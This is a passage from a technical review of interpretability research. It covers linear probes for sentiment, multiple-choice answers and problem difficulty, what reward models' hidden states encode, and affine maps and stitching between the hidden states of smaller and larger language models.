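Every sentence in Tigges and colleagues' template is about a film, so topic can't explain how their sentiment direction separates positive from negative. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the direction mostly reflects how positive or negative individual words are. For the most extreme words in ordinary web text, GPT-4's classifications matched the direction's 78–89% of the time, depending on the method.

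In later layers, the value at a word also reflects its context. In "Don't doubt it", the value at "doubt" starts negative and becomes positive. Across 27 examples of negation, between 78% and 100% of the values at negated words had flipped by layer 10, depending on the method. So even the smallest GPT-2 represents more than the valence of individual words, although Tigges and colleagues suspect that their single direction combines several narrower ones.

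It is less clear whether the direction represents the writer's attitude. The feelings in the stories about parties belong to John and Mary, and those in the emotion passages also belong to someone other than the writer. In film reviews, the writer's attitude usually matches the valence of the words. A better test would be a sentence such as "The film follows a dying miner through a wretched winter, and I have already booked to see it again." None of these studies systematically tested such sentences. On their evidence, the direction is best described as valence in context, whether the feeling belongs to the writer or to someone in the text.

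## Science questions: the correct answer, the chosen answer and the difficulty

Researchers who move from sentiment to science questions first have to decide what the probe should predict.

### Four labels for one question

Take the question about which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, with the options (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen and (D) helium. Suppose that a small model picks A, a larger one picks B, and 20% of school pupils get it wrong. A probe could then have any of these targets:

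| Target | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| The option the model will choose | A | B |
| The correct option | B | B |
| Whether the model will be right | No | Yes |
| How hard the question is for pupils | 20% wrong | 20% wrong |

A success probe has different labels to learn at each model size because the models differ in which options they choose and which questions they get right. The correct option and the difficulty of each question are the same for every model.

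A probe can score well on one target by predicting another. A probe that perfectly predicts a model's choices will match the correct option as often as the model does, which is 90% of the time if the model answers 90% of questions correctly, but only half the time if it answers half correctly. If right and wrong answers are spread evenly over the letters, a probe could also predict perfectly whether the model will be right without providing any information about the letter. Questions that are hard for pupils may be easy for the model.

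In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) probed Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of elementary and middle-school science questions. They trained the probes on the correct option but also describe the target as the option the model outputs. On easy questions the two are mostly the same, so the results can't show whether the probes detect the correct answer or the model's choice.

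To separate an option's position from its letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, left the options in order, and reused their trained probes. At the line break after the last option, probes on middle layers still found the position of the chosen option but not its new letter. Just before the model's reply, probes on late layers found the letter but not the position. The models seem to choose an option first and attach the letter later.

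### Options that give the answer away

*BenchMarker* (2026) discusses a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. The soda can is the only drink. Someone who hasn't seen the question but guesses that it is about recycling would also pick it.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on the options alone, without the questions, chose correctly 87% of the time on HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations. On a set with ten options per question, it reached 41%, where guessing would give 10%. The paper also cites evidence that models can often answer ARC questions from the options alone.

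This shortcut could also produce a misleading trend with model size. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) suggests that larger models are better at exploiting the options, even when the correct answer isn't among them. A probe for the correct option might then score higher on larger models because they are better at inferring the answer from the options, rather than because they encode more scientific knowledge. Running the same probe on prompts without the question would show how much of its score comes from the options.

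### When answers become readable during training

*Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada and colleagues, 2025) followed models through training instead of comparing sizes. It used 18 to 28 checkpoints from each of four models with about 7B parameters: OLMo 2, its predecessor OLMo 0724, the Japanese-English LLM-jp and, as a control, Amber.

Their regression runs in the opposite direction to a usual probe, from the answer labels to the neurons. Let $y_k$ be 1 if option $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The regression predicts the value of each neuron $j$ in a feed-forward layer, at the last token, as

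$$\hat a_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\, y_k$$

The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out questions, averaged over neurons. It measures how many of a layer's neurons vary with the correct answer and how closely, not how well a probe could predict the answer from them. If 100 of 10,000 neurons followed the answer perfectly and the rest not at all, the score would be 0.01, but an ordinary probe could predict the answer without error.

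On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, this score rose sharply in later layers after about 300 billion training tokens, and the models' own accuracy rose at the same time. Accuracy had first jumped at roughly 1 to 10 billion tokens, when the models began to follow the task's instructions, and then stalled. The curves for ARC were similar. The late rise was weaker in Amber, which never got far beyond following instructions.

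Pythia's training covered about 300 billion tokens. If its models followed the same timetable, training would have ended just as this information began to spread, which would make Pythia a poor choice for studying science questions.

In OLMo 2, largely the same neurons varied with the answer on MMLU and ARC. The correlation between neurons' scores on the two benchmarks was 0.864, compared with 0.029 between MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The MMLU and ARC prompts require a letter and the CommonsenseQA prompts require a number, so many of these neurons may simply respond to the letter of the answer. This is a simpler explanation for the overlap than a shared store of school knowledge.

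### The gap between probe and answer

Probes can sometimes identify a correct answer that the model doesn't give. For some factual questions in *Inside-Out* (2025), a probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model chose, both on the same hidden states. The table compares the models' own accuracy with that of the correct-option probe. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and BBQ-Age tests for stereotypes about age.

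| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe on it | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 90.9% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| MMLU, science and maths | 65.2% | 65.4% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% | 76.3% |
| BBQ-Age | 83.2% | 92.5% | 59.9% | 89.1% |

On science questions the gap is almost zero, and the probe seems mostly to detect the model's choice. Qwen was wrong on 34.8% of the MMLU questions, but the probe picked a different option from Qwen on only 10.3%. The probe must have picked the same wrong option as Qwen on at least 24.5% of the questions, even though it was trained on the correct answers.

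The large gaps may not all reflect unused knowledge. In BBQ, "undetermined" is the correct option for about half the questions. Llama chose it in only 13–27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38–51%. The probe was trained on labels from the same benchmark, so it could have learned how often that option is correct. Something similar may happen on TruthfulQA, where the true answer often contradicts a myth found in the false options.

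On TruthfulQA, the gap between the model's accuracy and its probe's was smaller in percentage points for the larger model, but hardly changed relative to the model's error rate. Qwen3 4B answered 56.5% of questions correctly and its probe 78.7%, a gap of 22 points. The 14B model answered 71.6% correctly and its probe 85.8%, a gap of 14 points. At both sizes, the probe's error rate was about half the model's.

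Park and colleagues also altered the hidden states so that the scores for the chosen option moved towards those for the correct option. This raised the 4B model's accuracy by 4.9 points and the 14B model's by 6.1, closing 22% of the smaller model's gap and 43% of the larger one's. The later layers of the larger model may respond more readily to the probe's signal, but two models on one benchmark are weak evidence.

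Acharya and colleagues studied the question in many more models, using spelling tasks instead of science questions. For a word's last letter, the gap fell from 42 percentage points in the smallest of their 16 models to 1 point in the largest. The probes on the largest models scored 99–100%, so the gap had to close as the models' answers improved. On a log-odds scale, which spreads out scores near 100%, the trend was weak enough to be due to chance ($r=-0.31$, $p=0.24$). In two counting tasks the gap stayed between 10 and 15 points at every size, and when models had to name the letter before a given letter, it seemed to grow with size.

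They also cite a study of mythological knowledge in 18 models, in which the gap did decrease with size. The gap shrinks for some kinds of knowledge, but there is no general trend. For school science, it was already close to zero in the 7B and 8B models, and smaller models would have to be tested to see whether it is large in them.

### Difficulty and success

In the largest study of difficulty, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models, using mathematics and programming problems. The base models come from Qwen2.5 and its Coder and Math versions, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, and range from 0.5B to 72B parameters. The others are instruction-tuned or specialised versions, including some distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

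For school competition problems, the difficulty labels come from item response theory, which estimates each problem's difficulty and each student's ability together. A problem that only strong students solve counts as hard. The programming problems also have labels based on human results, but the labels for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, are based on the results of language models. Lugoloobi and Russell scored each probe by the rank correlation $\rho$ between predicted and labelled difficulty, and fitted

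$$1-\rho = C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters.

| Problems | Difficulty based on | Range of $\rho$ | $\alpha$ | Effect of tenfold size on $1-\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | Students | 0.82–0.88 | 0.045 | × 0.90 |
| Programming | Human contestants | 0.52–0.81 | 0.066 | × 0.86 |
| School word problems | Language models | 0.37–0.58 | 0.020 | × 0.95 |

Difficulty for humans is therefore easy to read even in the smallest models, and the scores improve very slowly with size. Making a model ten times larger would raise a score of 0.84 to only about 0.86. The rise is also uneven. In competition maths, the scores for the Qwen2.5 base models were 0.843 at 1.5B, 0.838 at 7B, 0.841 at 14B and 0.874 at 72B. Each score is for the best layer and token position, which favours deeper models, so part of this small trend may be luck.

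Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for language models. But their two difficulty labels come from different sets of problems, so the result may only reflect that the school word problems vary less in difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the same competition problems for both labels. It measures difficulty for models by the probed model's own success rate over repeated attempts, instead of by other language models' results.

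Human difficulty was still easier to predict than the model's own success rate. On Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, the rank correlation was 0.85 for human difficulty and 0.64 for success rate. On the 7B model it was 0.87 and 0.64, so success was no easier to predict at the larger size. A classifier given only the words of the problem reached 0.72 for human difficulty and 0.47 for success, so a language model isn't needed to get much of the signal.

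When OpenAI's 20B open-weight model, GPT-OSS, reasoned for longer, the correlation for its own success fell from 0.58 to 0.40, while the correlation for human difficulty stayed at 0.83–0.84. Noise may explain some of the drop, because Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from only five attempts per problem, compared with 50 for the Qwen models. With so few attempts, a model that is nearly always right gets the same estimate on most problems, so a probe has few differences to rank.

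In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three model families, from 7B to 70B parameters, to predict whether a model would answer a factual question correctly. The probes used the hidden state after the question and before the first word of the answer. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

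None of this measures how hard a science question is. Easy2Hard-Bench, the source of the difficulty labels, includes ARC, but Lugoloobi and Russell left that part out.

### Readable facts and new learning

A fact that a probe can read may also be easier for a model to build on. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this by constructing new facts from old ones. They took a relation, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on some of the places, teaching it that the emblem of Paris is a crab, without stating the rule. If the model then gives "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data, it must have used what it already stored about continents.

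Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the hidden state at the subject's name. They first reduced each hidden state to 16 numbers to limit overfitting. They also measured recall, the model's own accuracy on the original relation. The experiment covered 70 relations and eleven models with 2B to 27B parameters.

In every model, relations with higher probe scores had better results on new subjects, with correlations of 0.87–0.92. After controlling for recall, the number of answers, the number of fine-tuning subjects and how often the subjects occur in ordinary text, the correlations were 0.70–0.82. Recall correlated with results on new subjects at 0.63–0.74, and at 0.40–0.58 after controlling for the probe score. The link between probe scores and results was about as strong in the 27B model as in the 2B model.

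Some of this link is expected, because the probe and the fine-tuned model both learn from labelled subjects and then sort new ones into the same groups. Both should therefore do well wherever places on the same continent have similar hidden states. The comparison with recall is more informative because it shows that a model can state a fact reliably and still fail to use it in learning a related one.

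The errors support the same conclusion. When a fine-tuned model gave Munich the label for Asia, for example, Mehri and Schütze checked whether Asia was among the top three answers for Munich from the probe or from the original model. The wrong answer was among the probe's top three in 21.5% of all such errors, compared with 8.8% after shuffling the wrong answers among subjects. It was among the original model's top three in 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

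## Reward modelling: what preference scores are read from

Unlike science questions, which have correct answers, human preference data records only people's choices between replies. A reward model is trained on many such choices to give each reply a single score. Developers use these scores to train chat models or to pick the best of several replies. Researchers can study reward models to learn how much the pretrained model already encodes about a reply's quality, how much reward training adds, and how both change with model size.

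### From two scores to a probability

To make a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the matrix that produces its logits with a single vector $w$, called the reward head. The model reads the prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, and the head turns the last layer's hidden state at the final token into a score:

$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)$$

The Bradley-Terry model converts the scores of two replies, $a$ and $b$, into the probability that a person prefers $a$:

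$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

Training minimises $-\log P$ for the reply that the person chose. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a 7B reward model scores two answers about what mitochondria do. A short, correct answer gets 1.23 and a long, wrong one gets −0.92. The difference is 2.15, so the probability of preferring the short answer is $1/(1+e^{-2.15})$, or about 0.90. The loss is 0.11 if the person chose the short answer and 2.26 if they chose the long one.

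Adding 10 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, so scores from different reward models aren't on a common scale.

Reward training usually adjusts the transformer as well as the head, so, unlike a probe, it can change what the hidden state contains. (The choices in the training data can also come from a smaller model instead of people, as in weak-to-strong training.)

### Preference in a frozen model

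If the transformer stays frozen and only the head is trained, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested almost exactly this setup on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The data were pairs of replies to the same conversation from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, and the probe read an average over the last 384 tokens instead of only the final token.

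The linear probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs. A small neural network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%, and one that read both replies together reached 65.6%. This 0.7-point difference is too small to settle whether the model stores preference as a comparison. Guessing gives about 50% on both preference and sentiment, but a last-token probe on the 1B Llama reached 93.5% on sentiment.

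The further training that Ouro-2.6B-Thinking received after pretraining seems to explain little of the result. In an earlier version of the test, which gave lower scores throughout, the probe reached 55.5% on the base model and 56.5% on the Thinking model, a difference that could be due to chance.

The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a larger trained network, but in that network's test the preferred reply always came first. When the order was reversed, accuracy fell to 19%, because in three quarters of pairs the network favoured whichever reply came first. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy was 64.7%.

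### Why sentiment is easier

Some of the gap between 93% and 62% comes from the labels. Most readers agree on whether a film review is favourable, but two people can reasonably prefer different replies. If a fraction $e$ of the labels go against the majority view, a probe that matches the majority with accuracy $a$ will score

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

If a quarter of the labels were reversed, for example, a perfect probe would score only 75%, and a measured 65% would correspond to a true accuracy of 80%. Some disagreement is expected under the Bradley-Terry model, where a probability of 0.90 for one reply means that one person in ten should choose the other.

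A preference also combines several qualities. In the mitochondria example, the better answer is both more accurate and shorter, so we can't tell from the two scores which quality the model rewarded. Reward training may also encourage conflicting qualities, such as giving the user what they asked for and refusing a dangerous request. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) looked for neurons tied to each aim by finding those whose activity had changed most from the base model. Zeroing these neurons affected the reward models' performance more than zeroing random ones.

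A probe might also use reply length as a shortcut. Length alone is a weak predictor in Kirin's data, where the longer reply is the preferred one in 51.8% of pairs. A probe could still use length less directly, for example by scoring long replies higher only when the request is open-ended. Ruling this out would require pairs of replies matched for length.

### Six qualities of a reply

Huo and colleagues built a benchmark, MRMBench, that probes for one quality at a time. Its harmlessness labels come from one public dataset, and its labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from another. Each reply has its own label, such as "succinct" or "verbose", so the probe doesn't compare pairs. The probe is a linear classifier on the final hidden state, which is also the reward head's input.

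The paper reports tests of 35 models with 2B to 27B parameters, including a few ordinary language models as baselines. It is inconsistent about whether the baselines had also received reward training. The table shows accuracy on the two-way version of each task.

| Quality | Always guessing the commonest label | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5% | 80.4% | 90.9% |
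| Helpfulness | 71.7% | 66.3% | 75.3% |
| Correctness | 74.5% | 69.4% | 77.2% |
| Coherence | 72.6% | 67.0% | 72.7% |
| Complexity | 90.9% | 89.1% | 91.2% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% | 82.2% |

The guessing column is an inference. Two unrelated reward models, with 2B and 3B parameters, score within 0.2 points of these same six values, and many others repeat some of them exactly, as they would if their probes gave every reply the same label. (The last column leaves out UltraRM-13B, whose results contain the same values but apparently in the wrong columns.)

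Only the harmlessness scores clearly support Huo and colleagues' conclusion that reward models capture human preferences effectively. The best scores for helpfulness and correctness are about three points above guessing, and those for the other three are about the same as guessing. Guessing would average 74.4%, compared with 75.2% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 80.6% for the best reward model.

But this doesn't show that the models lack the information. A hidden state probably contains something about how wordy a reply is. Each probe had only about 80 to 115 training steps, at a low learning rate, so many may not have finished learning. Accuracy can also miss what a probe has learned when over 80% of replies share a label, because a probe can rank verbose replies above succinct ones and still label them all succinct. On a harder version with three labels per quality, the best verbosity score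 was 70.1%, compared with about 62% for guessing.

Reward training may add more to a larger model, even where the pretrained models start out about equal, judging by harmlessness, the one quality with a clear signal. The baseline probes scored 68.7% on Gemma 2 2B and 70.2% on Gemma 2 27B. After reward training, the better of two 2B Gemma models reached 74.0%, while three 27B models reached 81.7–87.2%. However, the reward models came from different developers with different data, and scores in other families don't rise steadily with size. Two 8B models have the highest averages on MRMBench.

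Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe scores predict how useful a reward model is. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, then used each to train the same 8B chat model. For every quality, the probe score correlated above 0.8 with how often judges preferred the resulting chat model to the original. For overall performance, the correlation was 0.89 for the probe score and 0.34 for RewardBench, a standard benchmark that tests reward models on pairs of replies.

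That lead is impressive for a benchmark with so many scores near chance, but the ten reward models differ mainly in how much data they were trained on. More data would probably improve both the hidden states and the chat model, which would produce a high correlation even if the probed qualities had little effect on the chat model. A stronger test would use reward models trained on equal amounts of different data.

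### A few coordinates that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, study a reward based on correctness instead of human preference. The reward is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if not, so the value of a partly written answer is the chance that the model will finish it correctly.

Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network to read this value from the hidden state at one layer. Training moves the prediction at each token towards the prediction at the next token, and the final prediction towards the actual result. They then ranked the coordinates of the hidden state by the total size of the network's weights on them, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. Predictions made before the model began its answer hardly got worse, even with 99% of the coordinates removed. They call the remaining coordinates "value neurons".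 In a 7B Qwen2.5 model, 1% is about 36 of the 3,584 coordinates.

Predictions made before the model answered weren't very accurate. On the MATH500 problems, their AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.73 for four models with 0.8B to 8B parameters, and it did not rise with model size. For the 0.8B model, question length predicted success better, with an AUROC of 0.77. At the end of an answer, the value probes mostly had AUROCs above 0.8.

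After reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the 7B model solved 75.2% of MATH500 problems. Setting the top 1% of coordinates to zero in a single layer as the model ran cut this to 37.0% at layer 2 and 1.2% at layer 5. Zeroing random coordinates changed accuracy by less than two points. Zeroing the top coordinates at layer 2 did less damage on ARC science questions, where accuracy fell from 82.2% to 66.2%, and scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points.

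Xu and colleagues tentatively read this as a sign that the coordinates are specific to reward. General damage could produce the same pattern, since small errors can build up over the hundreds of tokens in a long solution, while recalling a fact takes only a few. They also acknowledge that the selected coordinates may overlap with ones with unusually large values, and that different training runs of the probe might select different coordinates. As a control, they zeroed coordinates already known to have outsized effects, which lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points. That makes large values less likely to be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the model uses the selected coordinates to estimate its chances of success.

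Largely the same coordinates recur across tasks. The sets found on two maths datasets and on ARC overlapped far more than chance would predict. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 7B still shared about 16 of its top 36 coordinates with the original model, where chance would give less than one.

The finding is weaker across sizes. Xu and colleagues found a small predictive subset in every model they tried, from 0.8B to 14B parameters, but they compared its positions only between models derived from the same weights. Comparing them between separately trained models of different sizes would first require a map between the models' hidden states.

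### Ten models score every word

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared how ten reward models, ranging from 2B to 27B parameters, scored the same replies. The prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

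All the models' rankings correlated positively, but some differed greatly. One developer built a 2B reward model on Gemma and a 3B one on Llama. The highest-scoring answer was "LOVE" for the 2B model and "freedom" for the 3B model. The 2B model's lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the 3B model's were mostly fragments of computer code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, perhaps because such words often appear in replies that people reject and the models learned that association as a shortcut.

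Models of similar size gave more similar rankings, as did models with the same base or developer. When Christian and colleagues entered these factors into one regression along with the models' places on the RewardBench leaderboard, size no longer helped to explain the similarities. Leaderboard place explained most of them, and base model explained a little of the rest. The regression can't rule out an effect of size, because the three 27B models also placed highest and all came from Gemma 2.

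The rankings also show that the reward depends on whether a word's sentiment suits the question. Positive words scored higher as answers to "the greatest thing ever", but negative words scored higher when the question asked for the worst. Common words also tended to score higher, which the researchers suspect is left over from pretraining, where frequent words are the safer prediction.

The models' hidden states may differ less than their scores. A reward head computes its score from one direction in the hidden state, so two models could represent love and freedom in the same way and still score them differently.

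### What reward training leaves in place

Differences in which words reward models prefer, such as "love" or "freedom", can begin before reward training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "friends". Across 27 versions of the positive question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pretrained Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

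To compare more sizes, they treated the difference between two language models as a reward. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that a Gemma and a Llama model give to a word, its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating. "Freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 sizes with seven Llama 3 models of 1B to 70B parameters. The gap was wider for larger Gemma models and, with one exception, for larger Llama models. This may partly reflect confidence, because if larger models put more of their probability on a favourite answer, the first factor and the gap both grow even if the models' preferences are no different. The comparison by size also uses only one question.

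Reward training narrows the gap. When Christian and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same 77,000 preference pairs with the same settings, the gap between the two shrank early, then levelled off about a third of the way through. With another dataset, removing most of that gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, but the same amount did not close the gap between either model and a reward model built on Qwen. These experiments used only 2B and 3B models, so nobody knows whether a larger model needs more data to lose its inherited bias.

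A preference probe moved from a Gemma model to a Llama model could therefore score replies wrongly even if the map between their hidden states were perfect, because the two reward models score replies by somewhat different criteria. This should be less of a problem between two sizes of one family, though the study didn't test that directly.

### How small a reward model can be

In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained reward models with only 150M and 400M parameters. The models are encoders, which process text in both directions. Instead of using a reward head, each model takes both replies together as input and fills in a blank to indicate which is better. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

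| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M, a separate model for each domain | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| 400M, a separate model for each domain | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| 400M, one model for all domains | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| Older 400M reward model | 82.8% | 38.5% | 73.4% |
| 70B reward model built on Llama 3 | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% |

On reasoning, which here means mathematics and code, a 400M-parameter model matched a 70B model, which is 175 times larger. The small models were close on safety and 11 points behind on chat. The comparison favours them because the 70B model scores each reply without seeing the other and has to handle every domain.

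The single 400M model that combined the domains did worse on average than the separate 150M models, so a small model may have trouble fitting several kinds of quality into one judgement. Larger models might have less trouble, but Pan didn't train any.

High accuracy on reasoning pairs may not require much reasoning. The older 400M model got only 38.5% of them right, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some feature must have consistently misled it. A model that learned to score that feature in the opposite direction would do better than chance without checking any mathematics.

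Fine-tuning the 400M model on ordinary conversations beforehand raised its chat score from 78.8% to 83.9%, about as much as increasing the model size from 150M to 400M had.

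## Linear maps between the hidden states of two sizes

Pythia 70M has a width of 512 and Pythia 160M has a width of 768, so moving a probe or a dictionary from the first to the second requires a map between their hidden states. Chen and colleagues fitted affine maps for three pairs of model sizes and measured how much each map loses.

### Fitting a pair of maps

Researchers run the same text through both models and, for every token, record the hidden state $x$ at a chosen layer of the small model and the hidden state $y$ at a chosen layer of the large one. This is simplest when the models share a tokenizer, because their tokens then line up. Chen and colleagues used 180,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long (128 for Gemma).

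They picked a layer in the small model and paired it with the layer in the large model that had the highest SVCCA score. For Pythia, this paired the state after 3 of the 70M model's 6 layers with the state after 4 of the 160M model's 12, so the best match was at a different relative depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) searched more broadly in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, fitting a linear map for every pairing of a layer in Qwen2.5 1.5B with a layer in Qwen2.5 14B. Layers at about the same relative depth mapped to each other best. They conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. But the pattern only shows which layers fit best, and even the best fit could miss computation that only the 14B model does.

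With the layers chosen, Chen and colleagues trained a map up and a map down together:

$$U(x)=xP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow,\qquad D(y)=yP_\downarrow+b_\downarrow$$

Training minimises the following sum, averaged over tokens, where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the mean squared error over coordinates:

$$\|U(x)-y\|^2+\|D(y)-x\|^2+\alpha\,\|D(U(x))-x\|^2+\alpha\,\|U(D(y))-y\|^2$$

The first two terms train each map to predict the other model's states. The last two, with $\alpha=1$, penalise the maps for failing to undo each other, and Chen and colleagues found that this penalty improved the results. But each of these last two terms uses only one model's states, so two maps could undo each other perfectly and still predict the other model's states badly. Accurately recovering a model's own states is therefore not evidence that the models are alike.

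One could instead train the map to lower the target model's next-token loss, but each training step would then require running the target's later layers and backpropagating through them. A low loss would also be weaker evidence that the two models' hidden states are similar. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) argues for matching the states directly, and cites a finding that maps can often connect distant layers of image classifiers with high accuracy.

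Like CKA, squared error depends mostly on the directions in which hidden states vary most, so a map can explain nearly all the variance and still lose information about sentiment.

### What stitching costs

To test whether the lost part matters, Chen and colleagues stitched the models together by running the early layers of one, mapping its hidden states to the other's, and running the other's later layers on the result. They then measured the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the stitched model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is $e$ raised to that loss. A perplexity of 23 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely tokens.

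The table converts their losses to perplexities. In the last column, the large model's states are mapped down to the small model's width and back up before the large model's later layers run.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small | Large, down and back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 36.6 | 23.1 | 54.1 | 67.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 21.5 | 16.0 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 16.6 |
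| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 26.6 | 15.3 | 14.3 |

Replacing the early layers of Pythia 160M with those of the 70M model raises perplexity from about 23 to about 54. The increase looks much smaller when measured in loss, at 27%. For Gemma, the same kind of replacement raises perplexity to two and a half times its original value, which is more than double the 2B model's own perplexity.

The published version of the study, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), describes the models' representation spaces as "highly similar". The GPT-2 pair fits this description best, because the stitched model that combines GPT-2 small's early layers with the larger model's later layers performs about as well as GPT-2 small. But none of the six one-way stitches outperforms the small model on its own, so the larger model's better layers bring no net gain.

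In the last column, the large Pythia model's own states pass through 512 numbers, and perplexity rises only to 27, so the small model's width can't be the main reason perplexity reaches 54 with its states. Those states must lack something that the later layers need, or store it in a form that a linear map can't recover.

In all three pairs, mapping from the large model down to the small one raises the loss less than mapping up, relative to the model that finishes the computation. The increase is 8–17% going down and 11–39% going up. This agrees with the theory that a large model keeps most of what a small one keeps, but the two percentages have different baselines. In absolute terms, the Pythia and GPT-2 stitches that finish in the large model predict text better than those that finish in the small one. Absolute perplexity is not a fair comparison either, because the large model's later layers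 are already better at prediction. Mapping down does better on both measures only in the Gemma pair.

### Final layers and attention caches

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted maps at the final layer so that one model's last hidden state could be fed into another model's output matrix. On 100 MMLU questions, Llama 3.2 1B scored 42% alone and Llama 3 8B scored 58%. Feeding the 8B model's mapped states into the 1B model's output matrix still gave 58%, while the reverse gave 36%. Both scores were close to that of the model that had read the question, as one would expect if a map can carry an answer across but can't add knowledge. The test is lenient, since the final hidden state only has to indicate one of four letters. In free-text generation, every source model below 4B parameters gave poor results, even when the target model was from the same family.

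Gorbett and Jana also tested linear maps at earlier layers of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was zero until the last one or two layers, and they conclude that linear compatibility appears only near the output. But they seem to have sent the mapped states directly to the output matrix, which expects final-layer states. Chen and colleagues instead applied a map at a middle layer, ran the rest of the target model, and got usable predictions.

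Other recent work maps one model's key-value cache to another's, so that the second model doesn't have to process the prompt itself. The cache holds vectors that attention computes from hidden states and stores for later tokens to use. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) fits a separate linear map for each attention head of the target model, using the few source layers that predict it best. *CacheBridge* (2026) tested a linear mapper of this kind from Qwen3 14B to 32B on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark. With the mapped cache, the 32B model kept between 66% and 99% of the quality it achieved by processing the prompt itself, depending on how strongly the fit penalised large weights.

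*BridgeKV* (Behnam, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) maps in the other direction, so that a large model processes the prompt and a small one generates the answer. This method beat fine-tuned small models in all 30 combinations of model pair and dataset, and closed up to 80% of the quality gap to the large model. The results are good evidence that a small model can use what a large one has computed, but much weaker evidence for a linear relation between their hidden states, because the maps are partly nonlinear and were also trained to make the small model match the large one's predictions.

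According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), two representations are functionally similar for a task only if good maps exist in both directions. A good map from a large model's states to a small one's is not enough to call the models equivalent, because the large model's states may contain everything in the small one's, plus more.

### Carrying a dictionary to a larger model

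Chen and colleagues' main application is to reuse sparse autoencoders, which are expensive to train. On the small model, the encoder and decoder compute

$$f=\sigma(xW_e+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=fW_d+b_d$$

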